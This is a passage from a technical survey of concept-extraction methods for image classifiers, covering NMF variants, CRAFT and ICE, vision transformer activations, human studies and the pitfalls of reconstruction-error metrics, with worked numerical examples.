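| Retina | ICE | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.455 |
| Retina | CRAFT | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.850 |

ICE kept more of the original predictions than CRAFT on the two collections of everyday photographs, as one might expect if crops produce somewhat unusual activations. The two methods had nearly the same insertion scores, but CRAFT did much better on deletion. Bhusal and colleagues found the same deletion result in all six combinations of three datasets and two networks.

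A low deletion score has more than one possible cause, so the scores don't establish that CRAFT's concepts are closer to what the classifier uses. If several concepts are each sufficient for the class, removing the most important one changes little, even when the ranking is perfect. ICE may divide the evidence for a class among many overlapping concepts, or the network itself may rely on many things at once, in which case a low score would be accurate.

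Factorising positions doesn't always give low scores either. Akash and colleagues' method also uses positions, but it learns only W. It fixes U in advance, using a separate model's estimates of how well each place in the image matches a list of phrases such as "pointy ears". This method scored 0.902 on deletion for ImageNet, but the score fell to 0.507 when NMF learned U from the same activations. The choice of rows is therefore only one of several things that affect the result, and these comparisons change several of them at once.

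A method can also find concepts from positions and display them with crops. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) took up to 60 images that a network assigned to a class and weighted each position by its estimated contribution to the class score, leaving out positions with a negative contribution. They factorised the result into six concepts. For each concept they found the best-matching crop among 50,000 photographs, then stacked the six crops into a single picture and gave it to the network.

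With concepts from the last block of a ResNet-50, the network assigned the stacked picture to the intended class for 94.1% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. That could be partly because the crops came from pictures of the class. When the test was repeated using only photographs that the network had labelled as something else, the figure was 71.0%. For instance, the network classified crops from pictures labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball together as "basketball". For concepts from an earlier layer, the two figures were 56.3% and 30.0%. The test shows that the crops together contain enough evidence for the class, though a person might still not understand any one of them.

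Positions seem the better choice for small parts or when the exact location matters. Crops work well when the viewer should be able to see all the evidence for a concept in the examples. There is little reason to average whole images when the network provides positions, because averaging produces the fewest and most mixed rows.

### Whether CRAFT helps people

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with a benchmark that some of them had helped develop for heatmaps. In each of three rounds, participants see five images, each with the network's prediction and an explanation, and then predict the network's output for seven new images without any explanation. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

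In each of the three tasks, the network had two possible answers. In the first, participants had to discover a bias in a network that distinguished huskies from wolves. The second used pictures of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. The third concerned a network's confusing mistakes on two species of fox. The first three rows of the table are heatmap methods.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
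|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT clearly performed best on the husky and wolf images. People who had trained with its explanations predicted the network's output correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people without explanations. The concept heatmaps accounted for a good part of the gain.

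On leaves, CRAFT's 86% accuracy was only about one percentage point above that of the simplest heatmap, a difference that could easily be chance with 32 people in the CRAFT group. On foxes, no method clearly helped. People who had trained with CRAFT were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and did worse than people without explanations. CRAFT therefore seems to work best for finding a simple bias, a weakness it shares with the heatmaps it was designed to improve on.

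The study also can't show whether crops are better than positions, because it didn't include ICE. Fel and colleagues report participant numbers only for ACE and the two versions of CRAFT (22 to 32 people per group), so the heatmap scores presumably come from the earlier benchmark, with different participants.

A separate experiment tested whether splitting concepts into sub-concepts at an earlier layer makes them more coherent. The 73 volunteers included 36 people who work in machine learning, recruited from the researchers' own laboratories and companies, and 37 without that expertise. They saw five crops from one class and picked the one that belonged to a different concept, which they would get right 20% of the time by guessing. Experts were right 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, while non-experts were right 61.1% and 67.0% of the time. The improvement was narrowly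 statistically significant for non-experts (p = 0.043) but not significant for experts (p = 0.18).

The volunteers also saw a crop next to two groups of examples, one for a concept and one for its sub-concept, and chose the group that suited the crop better. Both experts and non-experts chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time (p < 0.001). This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because the sub-concept is a narrower group that contains the crop. Its examples would probably look more like the crop even if the split had no deeper meaning.

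### Concepts that are hard to interpret

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label, so people may see what they expect in them. There is also no mathematical measure of how understandable a concept is, so comparing methods takes slow and expensive studies with people. They warn that the factorisation may not be unique, although their results varied little between runs. They also warn that CRAFT needs many images of a class to find useful concepts.

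They also ran CRAFT on a network with random weights, to check that the concepts depend on what a network has learned. For "chain saw", the concepts changed completely and mostly grouped crops by colour. This makes a later result in *Cluster Paths* (2025) look a little suspicious. That paper applied CRAFT to a network that classifies celebrity photographs, and the top concepts for the class "Bald" reflected yellow walls and dark backgrounds. The network may really use the background, if bald celebrities tend to pose in front of certain colours. Or NMF may have picked out backgrounds because they fill whole crops and so provide the purest samples. Changing the backgrounds and checking whether the predictions change would help distinguish these explanations.

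## Vision transformers: signed activations and the class token

DFF, ICE and CRAFT were built for networks that pass their activations through a ReLU, which makes them non-negative. Transformer layers don't end in a ReLU, so their activations can be negative, and researchers have to change either the activations or the method to factorise them. They also have to choose which of the 197 vectors per image (196 for patches and one for the class token) to include in the matrix.

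### Where the negative values come from

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, attribute transformers' negative activations to the GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU used in convolutional networks. The GELU does let some negative values through, though none below about −0.17, but it can't be the main cause. Dosovitskiy and colleagues placed it between the two linear layers of the small network that processes each token. The second layer can produce numbers of any sign and size, so tokens would still have negative coordinates if a ReLU replaced the GELU.

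Activations just before the classifier almost inevitably include negative values because the model applies layer normalisation there. This subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. The results average to zero, so some must be negative unless all are equal. The model then applies a learned scale and shift to each channel, but nothing in training favours values that would make every output positive.

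### Clipping and shifting

The crudest solution is to set every negative value to zero and run plain NMF:

minimise ‖max(A, 0) − UW‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) clip negative activations to zero to study how deliberately misleading changes to an image alter a network's concepts. They worked only with convolutional networks, and clipping doesn't change the block outputs in their two ResNets because each block already ends with a ReLU.

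Clipping a transformer's negative activations to zero would destroy information. The tokens (1, −4) and (1, −0.1) would both become (1, 0), although a class with weights (1, −1) would give them scores of 5 and 1.1. No factorisation of the clipped activations can recover this difference, and reconstruction error measured against them won't include the loss.

One could instead add a constant to the whole table, large enough to make every entry non-negative. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, tried this with their two methods for signed data, semi-NMF and convex NMF. They clustered the samples with each method and compared the clusters with the true classes. On a dataset with two classes, the shift lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 50.3% for semi-NMF and from 57.4% to 53.0% for convex NMF. One likely reason is that the concepts have to reproduce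 the large constant vector that the shift adds to every sample. A zero also no longer means that a channel is inactive. Ding et al. didn't run plain NMF on the shifted data, so this is only indirect evidence against shifting before NMF.

### Semi-NMF

Semi-NMF leaves the data alone and drops the constraint on the concept vectors:

minimise ‖A − UW‖² subject to U ≥ 0

Ding and colleagues derived semi-NMF by relaxing k-means, so that a row of U can contain any non-negative values instead of a single 1. As in NMF, a concept is either absent from a sample or present in some amount, but its vector can raise some channels and lower others.

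Their algorithm starts from a k-means clustering and adds 0.2 to every entry of U. It then alternates between two updates:

W ← (UᵀU)⁻¹ Uᵀ A

U ← U ∘ √( [(AWᵀ)⁺ + U(WWᵀ)⁻] / [(AWᵀ)⁻ + U(WWᵀ)⁺] )

W has no constraint, so its update is ordinary least squares, which gives the best concept vectors for the current coefficients in a single step. In the update for U, the superscript ⁺ keeps the positive entries of a table and replaces the rest with zeros, while ⁻ keeps the negative entries and drops their minus signs. The numerator contains the terms that should raise a coefficient, and the denominator contains those that should lower it. Both are non-negative, so U stays non-negative. If the tables contain no negative numbers, the fraction is the same as in Lee and Seung's update, but here the update uses its square root.

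Suppose the concept vectors are (4, −3, 1) and (0, 3, 1), and the sample (2, 0, 1) starts with coefficients of 1 and 1. The sample's dot products with the concepts are 9 and 1. The concepts' dot products with themselves are 26 and 10, and with each other −8. The new coefficients are √((9 + 8)/26) = 0.81 and √((1 + 8)/10) = 0.95, and the squared error falls from 5 to 2.3. Further updates move the coefficients towards 0.5 and 0.5, which reproduce the sample exactly.

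Ding and colleagues proved that their updates never increase the error. However, Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that a coefficient that reaches zero stays there, a denominator can be zero, and the updates may not converge even to a point where the error is locally flat. Solving exactly for one concept's coefficients at a time takes about as much computation per round and converges considerably faster.

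### What semi-NMF gives up

In the four-row example, plain NMF had only one exact solution with two concepts, wheel (2, 0, 1) and sky (0, 3, 1). Semi-NMF can replace wheel with (4, −3, 1), which is two units of wheel minus one of sky.

| Sample | Activations | Coefficients with (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) | Coefficients with (4, −3, 1) and (0, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
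| 2 | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 3, 2) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| 4 | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

Both solutions have zero error. The proof of uniqueness relied on the zero in channel 2 of sample 1, but now −1.5 and +1.5 can cancel there, as in PCA. Wheel minus any other amount of sky would work too, so there are infinitely many exact solutions.

The altered concept's coefficients are half of wheel's, so they rank the samples in the same order as before. The sky coefficients change even though the sky vector doesn't. Sample 4, which contains no sky, now has the same sky coefficient as sample 2, which contains only sky, so someone who looked at the strongest examples of "sky" could easily misread the concept. Explanations of the class score change as well. For the class with weights (1, −1, 1), the original solution attributes sample 1's score of 3 entirely to wheel. In the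 alternative, the altered concept adds 4 and sky subtracts 1.

Gillis and Kumar proved that the non-negativity constraint in semi-NMF restricts the reconstruction very little. Their construction starts with the best approximation from an SVD with k − 1 directions, whose coefficients can have either sign, and adds a vector equal to minus the sum of those directions. The k vectors add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all k coefficients of a sample doesn't change its reconstruction, and a large enough amount makes them all non-negative. Semi-NMF with k concepts can therefore reconstruct the data at least as well as an SVD with k − 1 directions. With a single SVD direction, the construction gives two concepts that point in opposite directions. These might at least be easier to interpret, because a viewer sees examples from both ends.

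The non-negativity constraint often doesn't increase the approximation error. If the rows of the best approximation with k directions all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, a simple transformation of the SVD gives an optimal semi-NMF. Non-negative data nearly always meet this condition, and Gillis and Kumar question whether semi-NMF makes sense for such data. Transformer activations from a single class could easily meet it too, since images of one class probably share a strong direction. The objective would then not favour readable concepts over a transformed SVD, and which of them a user gets would depend on the solver and its starting point.

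When the data don't lie on one side of a plane, finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even for k = 1, and a best solution may not exist. For the samples (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the concept vectors (1, δ) and (−1, δ) give a squared error of 2δ², which approaches zero as δ does. The third sample needs 1/(2δ) of each concept, so at δ = 0.01 its coefficients are both 50. At δ = 0 the concepts can't represent the third sample at all. Gillis and Kumar consider such cases unlikely in practice.

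### A sparsity penalty, and concepts in a captioning model

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, add a penalty on the coefficients and limit the length of each concept vector:

minimise ‖A − UW‖² + λ Σ u_ij subject to U ≥ 0 and ‖w_j‖ ≤ 1

Without the limit on length, one could avoid the penalty by making the concept vectors longer and the coefficients smaller. Parekh and colleagues added the penalty because they expected only a few concepts in any one sample. The penalty also reduces the ambiguity. In the four-row example, with the concept vectors scaled to length 1, the coefficients add up to 15.3 for wheel and sky and 22.8 for the alternative. Every other exact solution has concept vectors that are further apart and a larger total than wheel and sky. Like minimum-volume NMF, the penalty favours vectors that enclose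 the samples tightly, so it would also produce mixtures if there were no pure samples.

Parekh and colleagues applied this to a model that writes captions. A vision transformer processes the image, a connecting network condenses the result into ten vectors, and a language model turns these into text. To study the word "dog", they selected images where the word appeared in both the model's caption and a human caption. Each row of A is the language model's vector when it produces the word, taken from the layer before the output. They extracted 20 concepts per word. The language model's final step turns vectors into words, so they could illustrate each concept with typical words as well as images. The concepts for "dog" included black dogs, long hair, puppies and hot dogs.

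Parekh and colleagues then found the strongest concept in each new image and measured how well its words suited the picture, using a score from a separate network trained on images and captions. Semi-NMF averaged 0.610 for dogs, against 0.519 for random words and 0.783 for human captions. A simple baseline, which used the longest vectors in A as the concepts, scored 0.546 for dogs but beat semi-NMF for buses, by 0.667 to 0.634. The clearer benefit of semi-NMF was variety, as two of its dog concepts shared about 9% of their words on average, compared with 50% for k-means. PCA's concepts shared almost none, but their words suited new images less well. Parekh and colleagues set out to describe the model's internal vectors, so they didn't test whether the concepts affect the caption.

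### Convex NMF

Ding and colleagues' other method, convex NMF, requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of samples. With C for a table of weights that has k rows and n columns, W = CA, and the problem becomes

minimise ‖A − UCA‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0

Each row of C should sum to one, although rescaling U can compensate for any difference in scale. A can contain negative numbers because they carry over into W.

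In the four-row example, this constraint rules out (4, −3, 1) because no average of the samples can have a negative entry. Wheel and sky are again the only exact solution. The constraint has a stricter form of the sparsity penalty's weakness, because a concept vector can never lie outside the range of the samples. If every picture of a boat contains water, no weighted average of those pictures will give a boat without water.

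The constraint also raises the error somewhat. On a table of seven samples with five channels, Ding and colleagues reported errors of 0.27940 for the SVD, 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.30877 for convex NMF. The gap between the SVD and semi-NMF is tiny, as expected from Gillis and Kumar's results.

In return, convex NMF produces many more zeros. Across seven datasets, 82% to almost 100% of semi-NMF coefficients were above a very low threshold, compared with 49% to 64% for convex NMF. Unless one adds a penalty, semi-NMF therefore loses most of the readability that zeros in U provide.

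Convex NMF scales poorly to large tables because the standard updates use AAᵀ, which has an entry for every pair of rows. The patch tokens of 100 images make 19,600 rows, so AAᵀ has about 384 million entries.

Kowal and colleagues kept the table small by grouping tokens before the factorisation. They studied video transformers and used the keys, one of the learned projections that attention uses to compute similarity scores. For each attention head, a clustering algorithm divided each video into about 12 connected regions of space and time with similar keys. Averaging the keys over a region gave one row of A, so 30 videos made roughly 360 rows. The formula in their paper takes weighted averages of channels instead of samples, which would make the concept vectors non-negative and allow negative coefficients. This is probably a notation error, because Ding and colleagues, whose method they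 cite, store samples as columns.

One of the models tracks objects that disappear behind or inside other things. The concept that best matched the containers had an IoU of 73.8% with them, against 43.3% with random crops instead of regions. The model's own output, trained on labelled examples, reached 78.2%. These results support grouping by features, but none of the comparisons changed the factorisation, so they don't show whether convex NMF was a good choice.

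Kowal and colleagues also found that removing one concept at a time hardly affected performance, because transformers tolerate small disturbances in their attention layers. A test that deletes concepts singly could therefore make important ones look irrelevant. To rank the concepts, the team removed many at once, chosen at random across all layers, and averaged the effects over at least 4,000 repetitions.

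### Which vectors to factorise

With a convolutional network, the main choice was whether to factorise activations at individual positions or activations averaged over crops. A transformer also has a class token, and whether the classifier uses the patch tokens depends on the design.

| Row of A | Whether the last layer's vectors enter the class score | Heatmap | What the row leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
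| Class token | Yes, in the standard design | Not directly | Locations, and anything attention didn't pass on to it |
| Average of patch tokens | Yes, in models that end with averaging | Only by fitting coefficients at each token afterwards | Locations and differences between tokens |
| Every patch token | Only through the average, in models that end with averaging | Yes | The class token |

The class token is the natural choice for explaining a standard vision transformer's predictions. If the rows are class tokens after the final normalisation and a single linear layer follows, ICE's split of a score between the concepts and a residual is exact, without any averaging. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a single linear layer for fine-tuning, but their classifier had a hidden layer during the original training, and for that version the split is only approximate.

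The class token gives only one vector per image, so it can't show where a concept is. Dosovitskiy and colleagues traced attention back through all the layers to show which squares of the image the class token had taken information from, but this gives one map for the whole token rather than one for each concept. CRAFT's heatmap method would work, since it only needs to measure how a concept's coefficient responds to changes in the image. Running crops through the network separately also gives a rough location.

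Lee, Ham and Kim (2025), in *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling*, note that many later vision transformers, including the widely used Swin, have no class token and average the patch tokens instead. The choice barely affects accuracy, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues also found. Lee and colleagues report 72.14% on ImageNet for a small transformer with a class token and 72.40% with averaging.

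The class token and the average of the patch tokens aren't interchangeable within one trained network, even if training with either gives equal accuracy. A classifier trained on the class token has never received an average of patch tokens, so giving it a reconstructed average would reveal little about the network's real decisions.

Averaging over tokens also loses more information when values can be negative. If a channel is +3 at half the tokens and −3 at the other half, its average is zero, the same as in an image where the channel is zero everywhere. After a ReLU, the average is zero only if the channel is zero at every token.

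Using every patch token gives 196 rows per image and a heatmap for each concept, as in DFF. But in the standard design, the prediction doesn't depend on the last layer's patch tokens, so even a poor factorisation of them would get perfect fidelity. A meaningful test needs an earlier layer, from which attention can still carry information to the class token, or a model that averages its patch tokens at the end. Averaging within regions, as Kowal and colleagues do, is a compromise that gives fewer rows but keeps a rough map.

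### Comparing networks through their concepts

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) used class tokens to compare transformers with one another and with ResNets. For each class, its method, RSVC, measures how well one network's activations predict another network's concept coefficients.

1. Take images that the first network assigns to the class, cut them into crops, and run the crops through the network. A ResNet's row is the average over positions and a transformer's is the class token.
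2. Extract ten concepts, using NMF for a ResNet and semi-NMF for a transformer. Do the same for the second network with the images that it assigns to the class.
3. Pool the crops from both networks, run them all through each network, and find the coefficients by non-negative least squares with W held fixed.
4. Fit a linear map R from the second network's activations A₂ to the first network's coefficients U₁, with a penalty that keeps most of its entries at zero:

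minimise (1/n) ‖A₂R − U₁‖² + λ Σ |R_ij|

5. Apply the map to images that were not used to fit it, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual coefficients of each concept. A similarity of 1 means that the second network's activations predict the concept perfectly.

Correlating the two networks' coefficients directly is simpler, but it usually gave lower similarities. If one factorisation puts a dog's ears and snout in the same concept and the other separates them, the coefficients won't match even if both networks represent ears and snouts. RSVC avoids part of this problem by predicting from the second network's activations, which don't depend on its factorisation. The coefficients it predicts still depend on the first network's factorisation, which for a transformer is only one of the possible semi-NMF solutions the solver could have found.

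To check that the method can detect a known difference, the researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks on photographs of birds and added a small pink square to some of the pictures. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, a kind of duck, so it helped identify them. For the other, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. The first network developed a concept for the square, and the second network's similarity to it was close to zero. Two other eider concepts, the bird's black and white pattern and the water behind it, had high similarity. The result is convincing, but both networks were ResNets, so the experiment tested NMF on averaged positions and not semi-NMF on class tokens.

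A low similarity might still be unimportant, for example if the predictions are wrong only for images where the concept hardly matters. The researchers therefore ran a replacement test. They replaced the first network's coefficients for one concept with values predicted from the second network, rebuilt the activations, and ran the classifier on them. For comparison, they repeated this with values predicted from the first network's own activations.

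The worse the second network's predictions were, the more the reconstructed activations changed. The classifier's output also changed if the concept was important, but hardly changed if it was unimportant. This pattern roughly held for all four pairs of networks, including the transformers. It shows that similarity matters for the approximate classifier that runs on ten concepts. Both sides of the comparison used reconstructed activations, so the test doesn't measure what the ten concepts leave out of the real network.

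The fairest comparison between transformers used DINO and MAE, which were the same size and had both been trained on unlabelled images. DINO had learned to produce matching outputs for different views of an image, and MAE to fill in hidden parts of an image. After fine-tuning on birds, both had an accuracy of 71.2%. Their average similarity was 0.80 with each of two random seeds for fine-tuning. Two DINO networks that differed only in the fine-tuning seed had a similarity of 0.89.

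So the original training does seem to affect which concepts a network has, but two versions of the same network also show more than half of the gap between 0.80 and a perfect 1. Some of that gap may come from the regression. The researchers report no such comparison for two MAE networks, which might have been more similar to each other than the DINO pair, or less.

Comparisons between a ResNet and a transformer are much harder to interpret, because the architecture, the choice of row and the algorithm all change together. For instance, when RSVC predicted a network's concepts from its own activations, the more important concepts tended to be easier to predict for ResNets, while some important concepts in some transformers were hard to predict. This difference may arise because transformers organise information differently, because class tokens behave differently from averages, or because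 semi-NMF returned less well-defined concepts.

The same problem affects individual examples. RSVC couldn't use a small vision transformer to predict a ResNet-50 concept for hands lifting a barbell. Its predictions were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures with hands and people. The researchers conclude that the transformer doesn't represent this combination, but they used only its class token, and its patch tokens could still contain the information.

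To separate these explanations, one could factorise the class tokens and the averaged patch tokens of the same transformer, using the same crops, algorithm and number of concepts. None of the works described so far did this. Ideally the experiment would include one transformer trained with each kind of classifier, since the result might depend on which vector the network learned to use.

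## What reconstruction error measures and what it misses

NMF minimises reconstruction error, so the remaining error is an obvious way to judge a factorisation, but it is easy to misread. PCA always reconstructs at least as well as NMF with the same number of directions, yet people in the ICE study found PCA's concepts much harder to recognise. A high error may only reflect large activations. The model can also make a different prediction from the reconstructed activations even when the error is low.

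### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, pointed out that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all solve versions of one problem:

minimise ‖A − UW‖²

The versions differ in what they allow U and W to be. K-means allows a single 1 in each row of U. PCA requires concept vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and NMF forbids negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder uses a small neural network to compute U from A and limits how many coefficients per sample can be non-zero. Statisticians call this family of problems dictionary learning, with W as the dictionary, and they already had ways to score the results. Fel and colleagues used five measures:

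- Relative error is the reconstruction error divided by the size of A. (The paper gives no formula, but this is the usual meaning.)
- Sparsity is the share of coefficients that are zero. The text describes it as the share that are not, but the scores only make sense the other way round.
- Stability compares concept vectors from different subsets of 1,000 images. An algorithm pairs up the vectors from two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, then measures the similarity within each pair. Lower scores are better, so the table must report a distance.
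- Distribution distance is how far one would have to move the reconstructed activation vectors, on average, to turn them into the set of real ones. The paper labels it FID, although it is a 1-Wasserstein distance.
- The out-of-distribution score measures how far each reconstructed vector lies from the nearest real ones.

The experiment covered ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so most of these images were presumably crops. The activations came from the layer before the classifier. Each cell gives the scores for EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, all convolutional networks.

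| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Stability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distribution distance (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
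| Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

NMF's reconstruction error is only slightly higher than PCA's, and NMF ranks last on only one measure, a distribution distance on which it ties with k-means. Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise. That seems fair, although the best compromise depends on how much weight one gives each measure, and k-means is clearly better on sparsity and stability.

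The sparsity scores also show how complicated the explanations are. K-means uses one concept per sample, so 95% zeros implies about 20 concepts. With NMF on ResNet-50, 56% of the coefficients are non-zero, so a typical sample uses about 11 of the 20 concepts. The four-row example shows the same ordering. With two concepts, k-means has a relative error of 0.31 and half its coefficients are zero. NMF and PCA both have zero error, but three of NMF's eight coefficients are zero, while PCA has no zeros.

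PCA has low reconstruction error, but it looks for directions in which the samples vary, so if every picture of a dog shows a head, it may not return a concept for heads. Its reconstructions of post-ReLU activations can also contain negative values, which the classifier never received in training. K-means, by contrast, replaces each sample with a cluster centre. The centres are close to real data but represent its variety poorly.

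*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of the measures on three convolutional networks, using pictures of ambulances and recreational vehicles and a dataset of skin lesions. The methods ranked in the same order as before on sparsity and stability. NMF had a better out-of-distribution score than PCA on only one network, so that advantage may not be general.

On DenseNet-201, their relative error for the vehicles was 0.58 with NMF and 0.59 with PCA, and for the lesions it was 0.40 with NMF and 0.41 with PCA. PCA should never have the higher error when both methods are applied to the same table. Perhaps the researchers averaged a separate relative error for each row, or used different rows for fitting and testing. Papers should give the formula, since "relative error" can evidently mean several things.

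### Raw and relative error

In the four-row example, the squared entries of A add up to 52, so the size of A is √52 = 7.21. The best single concept leaves a squared error of 14.3, so the reconstruction error is √14.3 = 3.78 and the relative error is 3.78 / 7.21 = 0.52. The concept captures 1 − 0.52² = 0.73 of A's squared size.

Raw reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations, which can change without changing what the network computes. If every activation were ten times as large, the reconstruction error would be 37.8, but the relative error would still be 0.52 and the share captured 0.73. The concept would point in the same direction, and making the next layer's weights ten times smaller would keep the network's outputs the same.

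Raw error also depends on the size of the table. Duplicating the four rows would raise it from 3.78 to 5.35 without making any row harder to reconstruct. Many papers instead report the mean squared error, which is the squared error divided by the number of entries, here 14.3 / 12 = 1.19. It doesn't change when rows are duplicated, but it rises to 119 if the activations are ten times as large.

These problems affect the last-layer reconstruction errors that *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* reports for six networks, each with ten concepts. The paper compares networks by predicting one network's concepts from another's activations. The final column below shows the reported error divided by the square root of the number of channels.

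| Network | Rows and algorithm | Channels | Reported error | Error / √channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | averaged positions, NMF | 512 | 176.2 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-50 | averaged positions, NMF | 2,048 | 205.5 | 4.5 |
| ViT-S | class token, semi-NMF | 384 | 926.9 | 47.3 |
| ViT-L | class token, semi-NMF | 1,024 | 1,650.8 | 51.6 |
| DINO | class token, semi-NMF | 768 | 191.0 | 6.9 |
| MAE | class token, semi-NMF | 768 | 656.5 | 23.7 |

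The paper doesn't give a formula for the six errors it reports, but they are almost certainly raw errors. They can't be relative errors, because setting every coefficient to zero gives a relative error of exactly 1. Any sensible factorisation would score below that, and all six values are too large even as percentages.

These figures are not evidence that ViT-L's concepts are the worst or that semi-NMF on class tokens works less well than NMF on averages. If they are square roots of summed squared errors over the same number of rows, adjusting only for the number of channels reverses the order of the two ResNets and shrinks the gap between the two supervised transformers, ViT-S and ViT-L, from 78% to 9%.

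The final column still doesn't correct for the size of the activations. DINO and MAE have the same architecture and the same number of channels, yet MAE's error is 3.4 times as large. MAE's class tokens might be harder to describe with ten concepts, or they might just be vectors about 3.4 times as long. The layers the paper lists for transformers are the outputs of whole blocks, which normally come before the final layer normalisation, so nothing fixes a token's length there. Dividing each error by the size of the activations in its table would separate these possibilities, but the paper doesn't report those sizes.

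This matters for the paper's main results because the similarity scores depend on the concepts. The researchers note that reconstruction error varies between models and may explain some of the patterns they found. Without relative errors, a reader can't tell which networks this affects most.

### Why relative error can't rank pooling choices either

Relative error corrects for scale, but it still describes one particular table, and pooling changes the table. The example used to explain CRAFT had two images with two positions each:

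| Image | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 1) | (2, 1.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | (2, 3, 2) | (0, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 1.5) |

With a single concept, factorising the four positions gives an error of 4.16 and a relative error of 0.55. Factorising the two averages gives 1.19 and 0.26. The averages are easier to reconstruct because averaging removes most of the differences between positions. Those differences are missing from the table, so the error doesn't include their loss.

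With two concepts, wheel and sky reconstruct the averages perfectly, and so do the two averages themselves. If we hold each pair of concept vectors fixed and fit non-negative coefficients at the four positions, wheel and sky still have zero error, while the two averages have a relative error of 0.37. So two sets of concepts can reconstruct pooled data equally well but have very different errors on the data before pooling.

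A fairer comparison of pooling choices would test both sets of concept vectors on the same rows. Each set has an advantage on the kind of row it was learned from, either positions or averages, so it would be best to report errors on both. A transformer's class token and patch tokens have no common rows to test on, so a relative error of 0.3 for one and 0.5 for the other wouldn't show which gives the better explanation.

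Relative errors are also hard to compare between networks or datasets, because a higher baseline activation can lower them. Suppose we add 10 to every entry in the four-row example. The samples differ from one another exactly as before, and the error with one concept hardly changes, from 3.78 to 3.83. But the entries are now much larger, so the relative error falls from 0.52 to 0.09. A single concept close to the average row accounts for nearly all of the table, although it captures almost nothing about how the samples differ.

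To detect this, one can compare the squared error with that of a trivial reconstruction that replaces every row with the average row. In the original example, the trivial squared error is 18, so NMF's 14.3 is a reduction of only 21%. Adding 10 barely changes this reduction, to 19%. A large shared component might explain why Hossain and colleagues found a lower relative error for skin lesions than for vehicles on all three networks. Close-up pictures of skin look alike, so their activations probably have more in common than those of vehicles.

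### Measuring the error on new images

The most useful single figure is the relative error on held-out images, which are images that played no part in finding the concepts. The procedure is simple:

1. Divide the images into two sets, keeping all the crops or positions from one image in the same set.
2. Factorise the activations of the first set to get W.
3. Fit the coefficients for the second set by non-negative least squares, with W fixed.
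4. Divide the reconstruction error on the second set by the size of that set's activations.

The split has to be by image because crops from one photograph may overlap or show the same object. If half of a photograph's crops were used to find the concepts, the other half would be an easy test.

Reconstruction error on the original images can be misleadingly low, because NMF chooses W to fit those images. In the four-row example, the concepts wheel and sky reconstruct every sample perfectly, but they reconstruct the new sample (4, 0, 0) from earlier as (3.2, 0, 1.6), a relative error of 0.45. This held-out error shows that two concepts aren't enough for new images, which the error on the original rows would not reveal.

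Explanations are also mostly meant for new images. A user who has learned what 25 concepts look like wants to apply them to the next photograph, and the held-out error measures how much of that photograph's activations those concepts cover. Kůr and colleagues calculated errors on separate images in their study of averaging. The 2023 comparison, the study of six networks above and FACE don't describe doing this for their reconstruction errors.

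Held-out relative error should be reported with its formula and, for the reason above, with the error of the average row. Even then, it measures only coverage and can't show whether people understand the concepts or whether the network uses them.

### Choosing the number of concepts

The best possible error on the original images never rises as k grows, because an extra concept can always have coefficients of zero. The error reaches zero when every channel has its own concept, if not sooner, but that factorisation would explain nothing. Minimising the error therefore can't determine k.

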